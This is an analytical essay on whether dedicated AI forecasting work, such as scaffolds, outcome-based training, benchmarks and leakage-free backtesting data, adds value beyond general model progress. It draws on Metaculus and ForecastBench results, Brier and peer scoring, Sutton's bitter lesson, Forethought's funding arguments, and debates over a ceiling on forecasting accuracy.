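# Does dedicated AI forecasting work add anything beyond general model progress?

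## The parts of an AI forecaster and how it is scored

AI forecasting is the use of language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to estimate the probability of future events, such as who will win an election, whether a central bank will cut rates, or whether two countries will go to war. Researchers call this judgmental forecasting because the forecaster weighs news and background knowledge, whereas statistical forecasting extends a series of numbers. AI forecasts have improved in two ways. AI companies keep releasing models with more general capability, which is ability across many unrelated tasks and is usually summarised in a composite index. Other people do dedicated forecasting work, which includes writing software that guides a model through its research, training models on questions whose answers are now known, and building question sets and benchmarks. The question is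 what this dedicated work adds if the next general model will forecast better anyway.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early answer. It scored forecasts on 914 questions using a measure of error, where lower is better and always guessing 50% gets 0.25. The best of 14 models, with no access to news, scored 0.208. The paper's own system, which added news search and tuned prompts, scored 0.179, and the combined forecasts of human crowds scored 0.149. The dedicated work therefore closed about half the gap between the model and the crowd. But the model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and these scores don't show how much the same engineering would add to a 2026 model.

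### From question to probability

In early 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting platform that also runs tournaments for bots, asked whether OpenAI would file an S-1 before 15 March. An S-1 is the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

Besides a headline, a typical question gives the forecaster a background paragraph, criteria for deciding the answer, and opening and closing dates, according to Halawi and colleagues. The criteria matter a good deal here because companies can file confidentially. A similar prediction-market question listed by Struct counts a confidential filing only if OpenAI confirms it or credible outlets report it before the deadline. A bot that skips that clause may research the wrong event.

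The next part is search. In the system that Halawi and colleagues built, the model writes some search queries directly from the question and others from sub-questions, such as whether the company has hired banks or settled its legal structure. News services return articles, a cheaper model rates each one for relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system summarises those that rate highly enough. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the hedge fund Bridgewater in which the model chooses each query based on what the last one returned. Useful evidence is often quite mundane. When FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, forecast a related question in *When will OpenAI's shares begin trading publicly on a US stock exchange*, its system relied on a rule that a public S-1 must precede the investor roadshow by at least 15 days, and on a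 median of about four weeks between public filing and pricing in large US listings.

Then the model reads and reasons. Metaculus gives all its in-house bots the same prompt, which has the model write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that leads to No, a scenario that leads to Yes, and then a probability. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly. If the question is whether a filing will happen in the next few weeks, and it hasn't happened yet, the status quo is No, so these instructions alone should lower the probability.

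A forecaster needs more than one run because the same model with the same prompt can give quite different numbers. Alur and colleagues attribute this to missed facts, bad base rates and randomness. Suppose five runs on the OpenAI question give 6%, 10%, 12%, 15% and 40%. The mean is 16.6%, while the median is 12%, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest is about the same as the median. Halawi and colleagues used a trimmed mean. Alur and colleagues found simple averaging surprisingly hard to beat. Accuracy fell when they asked a model to read all the forecasts and settle on one, because it gave too much weight to outliers. They did better with a supervisor, a further model run that looks for disagreements and searches for facts to resolve them. If the 40% came from a rumour of an imminent filing, for example, the supervisor can check the rumour.

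The last step is a statistical correction. Alur and colleagues found that raw model probabilities are too close to 50%, so an event with a true chance of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. Platt scaling corrects this by multiplying the log-odds of the forecast, ln(p / (1 − p)), by one constant, adding another, and converting the result back into a probability. With a multiplier of 1.5 and nothing added, 12% becomes about 5%.

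That would have been a good forecast, because the answer in March was almost certainly No. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 June, nearly three months after the deadline, that it had "recently submitted" the document.

| Part | Plain model at Metaculus | Purpose-built forecaster | Where the skill comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Usually one fixed news feed | Queries that the model chooses and revises, often over several services | Dedicated work, running on general search products |
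| Reading and reasoning | One standard prompt | Longer procedures, sometimes with helper agents | Mostly the general model |
| Several forecasts | Five runs | Many runs, sometimes of different models | Dedicated work, though easy to copy |
| Aggregation | A simple aggregate | An average, or a supervisor with its own searches | Dedicated work |
| Final correction | None | Platt scaling or similar | Dedicated work |

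The software in the third column is a scaffold, which plans research, runs searches, makes several forecasts and combines them. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's scaffold used five minutes, 212 sources and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. *LEAP* (2026) notes that in recent systems the language model still produces the final forecast. Dedicated work can also change the model itself through outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the training reward is the score of a forecast once the event has resolved.

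A plain model, by contrast, is a general model with one standard prompt and at most a fixed news feed and simple averaging. The border between the two is not sharp. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes every forecaster as a loop in which the model takes an action, observes the result, updates its notes, and eventually gives a probability. If the loop has only one step and the only action allowed is the final answer, it is a single prompt, and all other forecasters lie on a scale that starts there.

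The choice of baseline affects the size of any claimed gain. The plain models of Halawi and colleagues had no news, while Metaculus gives its plain bots a search and five attempts. A scaffold therefore gets credit for finding news when it is compared with the 2024 baseline, but it has to find something better than the news feed already supplies when it is compared with the Metaculus bots. The line between forecasting scaffolds and general progress also changes over time. According to its maker, GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, sends its research to AskNews, Perplexity and GPT-5's own search, among others. Perplexity and GPT-5 are products for the general public, so part of what looks like a forecasting scaffold is general progress. Metaculus repeats the maker's description but declines to say which parts made the bot win.

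### Scores

The 2024 study used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster's Brier score is the average over many questions.

The squaring makes this a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule under which the score is the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, an honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of f when the true chance is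 p has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The second term penalizes any gap between f and p, in either direction, so the expected score is lowest when they are equal. With a true chance of 0.8, the expected score is 0.16 for an honest forecast, 0.17 for a forecast of 0.9, and 0.20 for a forecast of 0.6.

The first term, p(1 − p), comes from chance, and no skill can remove it. It is 0.25 for a coin-flip question and almost zero for a near-certain one, so Brier scores from different question sets are not comparable. A bot can look better than last year's bot because this year's questions were easier.

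The peer score deals with this by comparing forecasters on the same question. Metaculus takes the natural logarithm of the probability each forecaster gave to what actually happened, averages the difference between one forecaster and each of the others, and multiplies by 100. If three bots had given No a probability of 95%, 88% and 70% on the OpenAI question, their peer scores would be about +19, +8 and −27. The scores always sum to zero, so a bot's peer score falls if its forecasts stay as good as before while the other bots improve. For comparisons over time, Metaculus computes a separate skill score from head-to-head results, with GPT-4o fixed at zero.

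A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. If it says 80% on a hundred questions, about eighty should resolve Yes. Calibration is useful, but weak on its own. In a tournament where 35% of questions resolve Yes, a bot that answered 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts wouldn't separate likely events from unlikely ones. Xu and colleagues therefore describe the goal as sharpness subject to calibration, where sharp forecasts are those close to 0% or 100%.

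### Live tests and backtests

In a live evaluation, the forecaster answers before anyone knows the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard. Metaculus's bot tournaments and the public benchmark *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) both work this way. Both also recruit strong human forecasters for comparison. ForecastBench uses superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and Metaculus uses a selected group it calls Pros. The drawback is that a live test can take months, and by the time the outcomes are known, companies have often replaced the models tested.

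A backtest uses questions that have already resolved, so the tester doesn't have to wait for outcomes. The tester picks a past date and withholds all later information. For example, the model might answer the OpenAI question as if it were 1 February 2026, with a search tool that returns only articles published before then. A developer can get a result on hundreds of questions in days and compare versions of a scaffold. Halawi and colleagues got their score of 0.179 from a backtest on questions that opened after their models' training data ended.

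It is hard to keep information about the outcome from reaching the model, and any that does is called leakage. Paleka and colleagues found web pages with an old date and new content, and a search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 that still prominently showed the city's virology institute. The question itself can also reveal the answer. Anyone asked in 2025 to backtest whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 can infer that she did not, because the question could not have resolved Yes before 2026. Even small leaks distort scores substantially. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a pull on the forecast towards the truth. Without a leak, a forecast of 0.4 for an event that did not happen scores 0.16. A leak that pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.2, lowers the score to 0.04, which removes three quarters of the error.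 They also show that the usual safeguard, comparing scores before and after the end of a model's training data, can raise false alarms because models legitimately know more about the recent past. It flagged four of five leading models on questions that none of them could have memorised. Leakage can bias the comparison between general and dedicated progress in either direction, because a newer plain model may have been trained on the answers to old questions, while a scaffold with a better search tool has more chances to find them.

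### Accuracy, durability and cause

A differential gain is an improvement in forecasting over what general capability alone would give at the same date. Dividing it by the monthly improvement of plain models on the same scale gives a lead in months. In an invented example, a scaffold that beats its plain counterpart by 6 points while plain models gain 1.5 points a month has a four-month lead. This unit is convenient but not fixed, because the same 6 points equal fewer months if general models start improving faster. The lead also doesn't measure how long the gain will last. Additionality is a separate quantity, defined as the difference between what happens with a piece of funding and what would have happened without it.

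Arguments about dedicated AI forecasting work often conflate three claims: that it improves accuracy now, that the improvement lasts when new models come out, and that the funding caused the improvement. Each claim needs different evidence, and any of them can be false while another is true.

To show that dedicated work raises accuracy now, a tester should run the same underlying model with and without the scaffold, on the same questions and the same date. Halawi and colleagues came fairly close to this and found that dedicated work did raise accuracy in 2024, although their baseline had no access to news.

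Finding out whether a scaffold's advantage lasts requires testing the old scaffold on each new model, because a single tournament is not enough, however large the winning margin. The advantage might disappear if the new model already searches and double-checks its work unprompted. It might persist if it comes from something a single model cannot supply, such as averaging over the errors of several different models. It might also grow if stronger models make better use of the scaffold's tools.

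Accuracy data alone can't show whether funding caused a gain, because that depends on what people would have built without the money. Bridgewater's laboratory built its forecaster inside a firm with obvious reasons to want one, so the system could be accurate and durable without being an argument for grants. A grant can also pay for a scaffold that nobody else would have built that year, but if the next general model matches it, the grant only made the same accuracy available sooner. Benchmarks and datasets are harder to classify. Karger and colleagues publish forecasts and written reasoning from people and models for others to use in training. If an AI company trains its next general model on such material, the benefit will appear in the plain model's score, and a comparison of scaffolds with plain models will count it as general progress.

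## What funding changes if models improve anyway

If a foundation funds a forecasting scaffold and models soon forecast as well without it, the grant has bought only months of better forecasts, or less if a trading firm was about to build the same thing. Sceptics conclude that such grants change very little, but some premises of their argument are much weaker than others.

### The bitter lesson

The argument goes back to Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have beaten, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers plan as if their supply of it were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. But soon after a typical project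 ends, far more computation becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it gets better results.

Sutton gives four examples. The program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Deep learning, which uses even less human knowledge, then beat the statistical models. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed features, such as edges, with neural networks. Sutton accepts that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, but he thinks the gains then level off and the approach can even hold back progress.

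Metaculus's standard prompt contains this sort of knowledge, because its steps follow the way careful human forecasters work. Sutton warns that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run".

Lukas Finnveden applied the warning to forecasting in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought. "AI for epistemics" is Forethought's term for AI that helps people work out what is true. Finnveden expects much of the work that improves accuracy in the short run to stop mattering within a couple of years, either because more computation makes it unnecessary or because people with more money do it better. He doubts that future AI forecasters will follow hard-coded steps, but he thinks they will still look up base rates when that helps.

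The full sceptical argument therefore runs as follows:

1. Dedicated work improves forecasts mainly by building in human knowledge of how to forecast.
2. More computation makes that knowledge redundant within a couple of years.
3. Where dedicated work does scale with computation, richer organisations will do it anyway.
4. Having a better forecaster slightly earlier is worth little.

Only part of a scaffold is human knowledge, though, such as the fixed order of steps and the reminder that the world changes slowly. Running a model fifty times instead of five, or letting it search until it stops finding anything new, uses more computation, and outcome-based reinforcement learning is a form of the learning that Sutton recommends. A strict reading of the bitter lesson therefore counts against clever prompts but supports some other dedicated work.

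The estimate of a couple of years is Finnveden's own and doesn't come from Sutton's history, in which speech recognition took decades to change over. The history also doesn't show that all built-in knowledge goes out of date. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which builds in the assumption that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture.

It is also unclear how far the lesson extends beyond his examples. DeLong (2025), who reprinted the essay in *The Bitter Lesson*, asked which problems are enough like search and learning for it to apply. Forecasting may be a borderline case. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, but a forecasting model has to wait for real events, each of which happens only once, however much computation its owner has. Asking more questions about each day helps, but many of those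 questions concern the same few events. The better argument that scaffolds will be short-lived is that AI companies replace their models every few months, and each new model may do unprompted what used to need a scaffold.

### Two tests of durability

If some gains fade faster than others, a funder can try to pick the ones that last. Finnveden proposes choosing problems that more computation would not solve by default and that the AI industry does not already have strong incentives to solve. The second criterion rules out methods for training on synthetic data and for making AI agents that work for longer or use software made for humans. All of these would improve forecasts, but AI companies will put huge effort into them regardless.

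Work that passes one test tends to fail the other. Companies with a lot of computation are drawn to work that scales well with it, while the work they ignore is often hand-crafted and soon outdated. A search loop in which the model chooses its own queries passes the computation test but fails the incentive test, because every AI company wants its agents to search well. A carefully worded forecasting prompt passes the incentive test but fails the computation test.

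Of the projects that Finnveden thinks pass both, three concern forecasting directly. One is to automate the writing and resolving of questions. An AI would write questions about what tomorrow's newspaper will report, other AIs would forecast the answers, and others would read the next day's paper and record what happened. Developers could then use computation to generate training data. He expects this to work best at short range, where there is enough data for a model to learn habits that nobody could write down. For questions that take one to twelve months to resolve, there should be enough data to learn which styles of reasoning do better. Beyond a year there are no outcomes to train on, so developers would have to rely on human feedback, guided by what had worked at medium range.

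Finnveden worried in 2024 that models were not quite good enough to do this easily, and that it might be much easier with the next generation of models. A funder can therefore save money by waiting a year, even when a project would produce something durable.

Another project is to build benchmarks. A good benchmark can stay useful longer than any scaffold because developers keep trying to beat it, and it shows outsiders how good the systems have become. Like question generation, building benchmarks doesn't put a human theory of forecasting into the model.

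The third project is to work out the dates of old text, so that researchers can run backtests without leakage. They could check whether a page appears in older copies of the web, read its metadata, or have a model guess the date. Labelling a new page as old is the more serious mistake because it can leak the answer, while labelling an old page as new only removes some usable data. Halawi and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only a few websites with reliable dates, but Finnveden points out that this cut their system off from most of the web.

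A more ambitious version is to train a model on text in chronological order. Each copy saved along the way would have been trained only on text from before a certain date, so researchers could use the copies to test long-range forecasting on decades of history. But developers may want to show a model the same text several times, which is hard to do in strict date order. An AI company would also have to commit to the method before starting an expensive training run, and it is unlikely to do so until smaller trials show that the ordering doesn't make the model worse.

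Chronological training looks like the best candidate for a grant. Most customers want a model that knows about last month, so companies have little commercial reason to build one whose knowledge stops in 2015. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, a later article about how automated research would affect the field, also suggests that the most useful near-term investment in forecasting may be data infrastructure. Its example is models with strict historical cutoffs.

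The article is less encouraging about forecasting in general. According to the article, model quality was the main constraint on such tools two years earlier. Many useful tools would now work with existing models but don't exist because nobody has put in the effort to build them. As AI takes over more research and programming, anyone with enough computation will be able to build strong tools quickly. The scarce resources will then be computation, people's trust, and ground truth, meaning a way to tell whether a tool's answers are right.

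Forecasting does well on this list, which weakens the case for grants. Outcomes provide the ground truth, a public record of good forecasts builds trust, and appetite for investment "probably already exists", though Forethought gives no figures for any of this. If development effort is the constraint, a grant can do more now than it could when models were too weak, or than it will once automated research makes building cheap. Very long-range forecasting is a partial exception. Few traders will pay for a forecast of 2045, and although the question has a well-defined answer, developers can't train on it until the outcome is known.

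### Demonstrations, track records and people

A scaffold may still be valuable after its accuracy advantage has gone. Finnveden thinks a working AI forecaster could show governments and AI companies early on what such systems can do. They might then invest in better ones, test them more seriously, or start to worry that AI companies could get far ahead of everyone else in understanding the world. This benefit doesn't depend on whether the method carries over to later models.

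Finnveden is only moderately keen on the idea. He suspects that people may judge AI by how clever a model seems overall, or by its scores on other tasks, and pay little attention to forecasting. Human forecasting has also failed to catch on widely, though its methods are useful. But he argues that AI developers already score their systems numerically, so scored forecasts would require less cultural change there than in most human professions.

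Demonstrations have become more common since he wrote. Metaculus enters plain models in its tournaments, and one founder told Astral Codex Ten that his bot had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Such claims attract attention without grant funding.

Track records are harder to replace. Three years of live forecasts take three years to collect on any budget, so a funder who waits for better models before starting will get the record later. The record is also evidence about a particular system. If the developer swaps in a new model under the same name, users have to decide how far the old results still apply.

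Finnveden also expects people who work on today's systems to learn skills that help them improve later ones faster. This seems right, although some of them would have learned similar skills at a trading firm or an AI company. He would like forecasting teams to start inside AI companies, partly because outside groups may fall behind if the companies have better models internally than they release.

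### A few months at the right time

The last step of the sceptical argument is that getting something slightly earlier is worth little. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt dispute this in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They concede that nobody is likely to bring an important application forward by decades, and that the speed-up may be only weeks or months where the commercial value is obvious. But they think it could be many months or even years for applications with weaker incentives.

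They care most about the order in which technologies arrive. Outcomes may be very different if a tool that reduces a danger arrives before the capability that creates the danger, and a small speed-up can be enough to change which comes first. They therefore think a scaffold can be worth building even if the next generation of models makes it obsolete, as long as it is in use during a critical period or speeds up later work, for example by producing useful data.

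As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose a trusted forecasting tool could arrive anywhere from 24 months before some dangerous capability to 24 months after it, with every gap equally likely. A grant that speeds up the tool by three months changes which comes first only if the tool would otherwise have been up to three months late. The probability of that is 3/48, or about 6%, and for a one-month speed-up it is about 2%. A grant with a 6% chance of changing the order is extremely good value if having the tool first would prevent a war, but probably a waste of money if it would only slightly improve a bank's planning.

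This argument also applies less strongly to forecasting than to some of the other tools on their list. Software that screens DNA orders can stop someone from making a dangerous virus. A forecast protects people only if a decision-maker asks the right question, believes the answer and acts on it. Getting accurate forecasts three months earlier may therefore speed up decisions by much less than three months, or not at all.

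Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) considers the objection that market forces will cancel out the effort. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, a grant may displace commercial work that would have happened anyway, or automation may later make the result trivial to copy. The paper replies that these forces take time, perhaps a year or two for the market, and that funders can choose areas the market neglects. It also recommends good datasets over scaffolds built for one model, since a change in the technology is less likely to make the data useless. This fits Finnveden's tests but can conflict with the argument about order, because datasets usually take a long time to become useful and the critical period may be over by then.

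### Counting point-months

To compare these claims, suppose a scaffold adds 8 points of accuracy, models without it gain 1 point a month, and the funder looks 24 months ahead. We can measure the scaffold's benefit in point-months, where a point-month is one extra point of accuracy that lasts for one month. These numbers are invented, but they are fairly close to the nine-month lead and 0.9 points a month that Astral Codex Ten takes from Metaculus.

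| What happens | Calculation | Point-months |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold stays on its original model | 8 × 8 / 2 | 32 |
| The scaffold moves to each new model and keeps its full gain | 8 × 24 | 192 |
| The scaffold moves, but its gain halves every nine months | 8 × (9 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−24/9)) | about 88 |
| The scaffold keeps its full gain, but others would have built it three months later | 8 × 3 | 24 |

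The frozen scaffold's lead falls by a point a month and reaches zero after eight months, so its total is the area of a triangle. In the last row, the scaffold works for the full two years, but the grant gets credit for only three months because after that the scaffold would have existed without the grant.

The same rule applies to scaffolds whose advantage fades as models improve. If others would have built an equivalent later, the grant's effect is the advantage the scaffold provided before then.

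| Delay before others would have built it | Frozen scaffold | Gain halves every nine months | Full gain on each new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 | 21 | 24 |
| 6 months | 30 | 38 | 48 |
| 12 months | 32 | 63 | 96 |
| 24 months or more | 32 | 88 | 192 |

With a delay of three months, durability hardly matters: the best scaffold yields 24 point-months and the worst 20. With a delay of two years, durability makes a sixfold difference. So the result depends mainly on how soon someone else would have done the work, and the bitter lesson becomes important only if that delay is more than about six months. Forethought's remark that investors are probably already interested in forecasting suggests a short delay (the top of the table), but the market might take a year or two to adjust, which suggests a long one (the bottom).

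The speed of general progress matters less than the sceptical argument implies. The total benefit of a frozen scaffold is the square of its initial gain divided by twice the monthly improvement of plain models. For an 8-point gain, the total would fall from 32 point-months to 16 if plain models gained 2 points a month instead of 1. But if the scaffold moves to each new model and keeps its full gain, the speed of plain models doesn't affect the total. At the faster rate, its lead would shrink from eight months to four, yet users would still get forecasts 8 points better than a plain model's.

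Moving a scaffold to each new model costs money, however, because someone has to test it and repair whatever no longer works. A grant that ends at launch pays for only the frozen scaffold's 32 point-months unless someone else takes over the maintenance.

The table also leaves out work that improves plain models. For example, if AI companies used a public question set in training and this raised the gain of plain models from 1 point a month to 1.05, the models would be 1.2 points better after 24 months than they would have been otherwise. The cumulative gain would be about 14 point-months by then and about 58 after 48 months. Everyone who uses the models would benefit.

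Point-months treat every month as equally valuable, which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt deny. The frozen scaffold totals 32 point-months, but it offers 3 extra points if the decision that matters comes in month 5 and none if it comes in month 9.

### A ceiling on accuracy

So far the model assumes that plain models can keep gaining a point a month. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, they argue that forecasting has a high "irreducible error", or error due to chance in the events themselves, and that human performance is already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. But Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave a 60% probability that AIs would meaningfully outperform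 most trained humans at this by the end of November 2026.

In terms of the Brier score, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that most of a good forecaster's score comes from the chance term, p(1 − p). But nobody can observe p. An event that looks like a coin flip to someone who has read the newspapers may look nearly certain to someone who has understood them better.

In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves offers evidence that forecasting accuracy has a low ceiling. He and his coauthors found that prediction markets did only slightly better than polls and very simple statistical models at predicting American football, baseball and film box office revenue. Reeves thinks most things people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather, and he expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting.

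Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that the markets' gains were larger than they sound. The markets had reduced the typical error by about 3% for sport and 6% for films, but in sport, their improvement over a model that knew the teams' records was half as large as the improvement from adding those records to the model. Sport is also unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games close. Markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points on the sports questions, whereas Metaculus's Pros beat it by 0.13 on their questions. Reeves and his coauthors had anticipated the point about close games and found that the markets' advantage stayed small in lopsided ones. That answers part of Alexander's objection, but it doesn't explain the Metaculus figures. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go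 far beyond the best humans.

He also guesses at a ceiling for AI forecasting, on a scale where Metaculus's Pros score about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. If AI improves on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, the ceiling is 56. If it improves on Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, by as much as that team improved on ordinary superforecasters, the ceiling is 65. An analogy with chess programs gives 85. He calls this napkin maths and admits to relying on AI for some of it, so the estimates mainly show how uncertain the ceiling is. Even at the highest ceiling, AI would still be far from certain about many events. For an event that is going to happen and that a prediction market puts at 50%, he estimates that forecasters at the three ceilings would on average say 54%, 56% and 62%, respectively.

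None of these ceilings would affect the two-year totals. The best plain models score about 20 on Alexander's scale, so at a point a month they would reach 44 after two years, and a scaffold with a constant 8-point gain would reach 52. A ceiling at 36, just above the Pros, would halve the scaffold's total gain from 192 point-months to 96, because the scaffold would reach the ceiling after 8 months and plain models would catch up after 16.

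In practice, progress would probably slow as models neared a ceiling. Suppose plain models start 16 points below it and close a constant share of the remaining gap each month, initially 1 point, while a scaffold always halves whatever gap is left. The scaffold starts 8 points ahead. After about 11 months, plain models have halved the gap on their own, so the lead is 4 points, and after 22 months it is 2. But plain models always need another 11 months to reach the scaffold's current level, so the lead in months never shrinks. Near a ceiling, a scaffold can therefore stay almost a year ahead while its forecasts become practically indistinguishable from a plain model's.

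## Does forecasting accuracy follow general capability?

The two-year totals in the last section assumed that plain models gain about a point of accuracy a month. Testers estimate such rates by giving different models the same prompt. If forecasting accuracy rises consistently with general capability, forecasts will improve even without dedicated work. If the two are only weakly related, a much better general model may still be a mediocre forecaster, and dedicated work has more room to help.

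### Early correlations

When Karger and colleagues launched ForecastBench in 2024, they found that models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, tended to forecast more accurately. Across 17 models, the correlation between Arena rating and Brier score (lower is better) was −0.68. On the fitted line, a model with 100 more Arena points had a Brier score about 0.03 lower. The correlation with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, was −0.67, and each tenfold increase in compute went with a Brier score about 0.028 lower.

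For comparison, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared 17 general benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So in 2024 forecasting looked about as closely tied to general capability as most other benchmarks.

The evidence was thin, though. Arena ratings accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in Brier scores, and with 17 models the true correlation could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The compute estimate was even weaker, since its p-value of 0.046 implies that it used only about nine models. Karger and colleagues extrapolated the compute trend to estimate how much compute a model would need to match superforecasters, and the top of their 95% interval was almost 900 times the bottom.

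### Two trends and what they include

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, estimated in October 2025 that the best models' difficulty-adjusted Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 points a year (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, scored 0.101. Superforecasters scored 0.081.

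In January 2026 the institute reported a similar rate. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.117, with a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 a year later, at 0.102. xAI let Grok search the web and X, gave it a tool for running Python, and averaged eight of its forecasts, so some of the 0.015-point improvement may come from tools and averaging. The scoring scale had also shifted. The superforecasters' 0.017-point lead over Grok puts them at 0.085, compared with 0.081 three months earlier, although they had made no new forecasts.

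A bigger problem with the 0.016 estimate is that it comes mostly from ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard. Half of the questions there come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the prompt includes the current market forecast. GPT-4.5 mostly copied that forecast. Its answers had a 0.994 correlation with the market's, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the same number.

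*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much seeing the market price improves models' forecasts. ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the price, and reports a Brier Index. According to Epoch AI, perfect forecasts score 100% on this index and an uninformed guess scores 50%. On market questions, the models typically scored 51.5% without the price and 68.1% with it, so nearly all the skill they showed on these questions came from the price in the prompt. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9%, slightly better than the models did.

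The baseline leaderboard is a better measure of plain models, because its prompts include no market prices and the models have no tools. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that scores on its market questions improved by 0.036 Brier points a year, more than twice the headline rate. This makes sense, because a model that can copy an accurate price has little room to improve. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard, which would remove one of the few long-running tests of models without tools or market prices.

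Metaculus estimates that plain models gain about 0.9 points a month on its skill scale, which sets GPT-4o at zero. GPT-5.1 scored about 16, a year and a half after GPT-4o's release. The scale is logarithmic, so on yes-or-no questions, a year's gain of about 11 points is roughly equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the correct answer from 60% to 67%.

| | Metaculus plain bots | ForecastBench baseline | ForecastBench tournament |
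|---|---|---|---|
| News | A news search | None | None for the institute's plain runs; outside entrants may add it |
| Market price in the prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Forecasts per question | Five, aggregated | One | Up to the entrant |
| Question types | Yes-or-no, numeric, multiple-choice | Yes-or-no | Yes-or-no |
| Reported progress | 0.9 points a month | 0.036 Brier points a year on market questions | 0.016 Brier points a year on all questions |

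A new model can improve its Metaculus ranking by making better use of news articles, but on the ForecastBench baseline it can improve only by knowing more or reasoning better. This difference may have grown since 2024, when Karger and colleagues found that giving models recent news did not improve their scores.

Metaculus also fits its trend only to models that had the best score when they came out. Some of them were probably lucky as well as good, and if a company tests enough equally skilled models, the record will rise by chance. The trend is therefore a reasonable guide to the best plain model, but it overstates what to expect from the next release.

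In February 2026, Metaculus projected that models could overtake its community forecast by April and its Pros by mid-2027. The first date seems to have been slightly too early. In June, Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* ranked Claude Opus 4.5 first among plain models with a score of 19.5, compared with 22.4 for the community and 36.0 for the Pros. The gap between Opus 4.5 and the community was equal to about three months of progress. But the list included no models newer than roughly GPT-5.2, so a newer model may already have caught up with the community.

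### Sixty-five bots with one prompt

Forecasting accuracy can follow a trend over several years even if models released a few months apart often depart from it. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own, each with a different model or search service, and compared them with one another on 297 scored questions. Nearly all used the standard prompt. The table gives average peer scores for some of the bots.

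| Rank | Model | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 11.3 | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, high reasoning | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
| 3 | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 8.6 | 5.1 to 12.1 |
| 4 | o3 | 8.5 | 5.2 to 11.7 |
| 7 | GPT-4.1, optimised prompt | 6.8 | 3.1 to 10.6 |
| 9 | GPT-5.2, standard | 6.5 | 3.7 to 9.3 |
| 12 | DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning | 5.9 | 1.8 to 10.0 |
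| Below 12 | GPT-5.1, standard | 4.6 | 1.3 to 7.8 |

The models did not finish in order of general capability. GPT-5.2 finished below its predecessor, GPT-5.1, and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, came fourth against models from late 2025.

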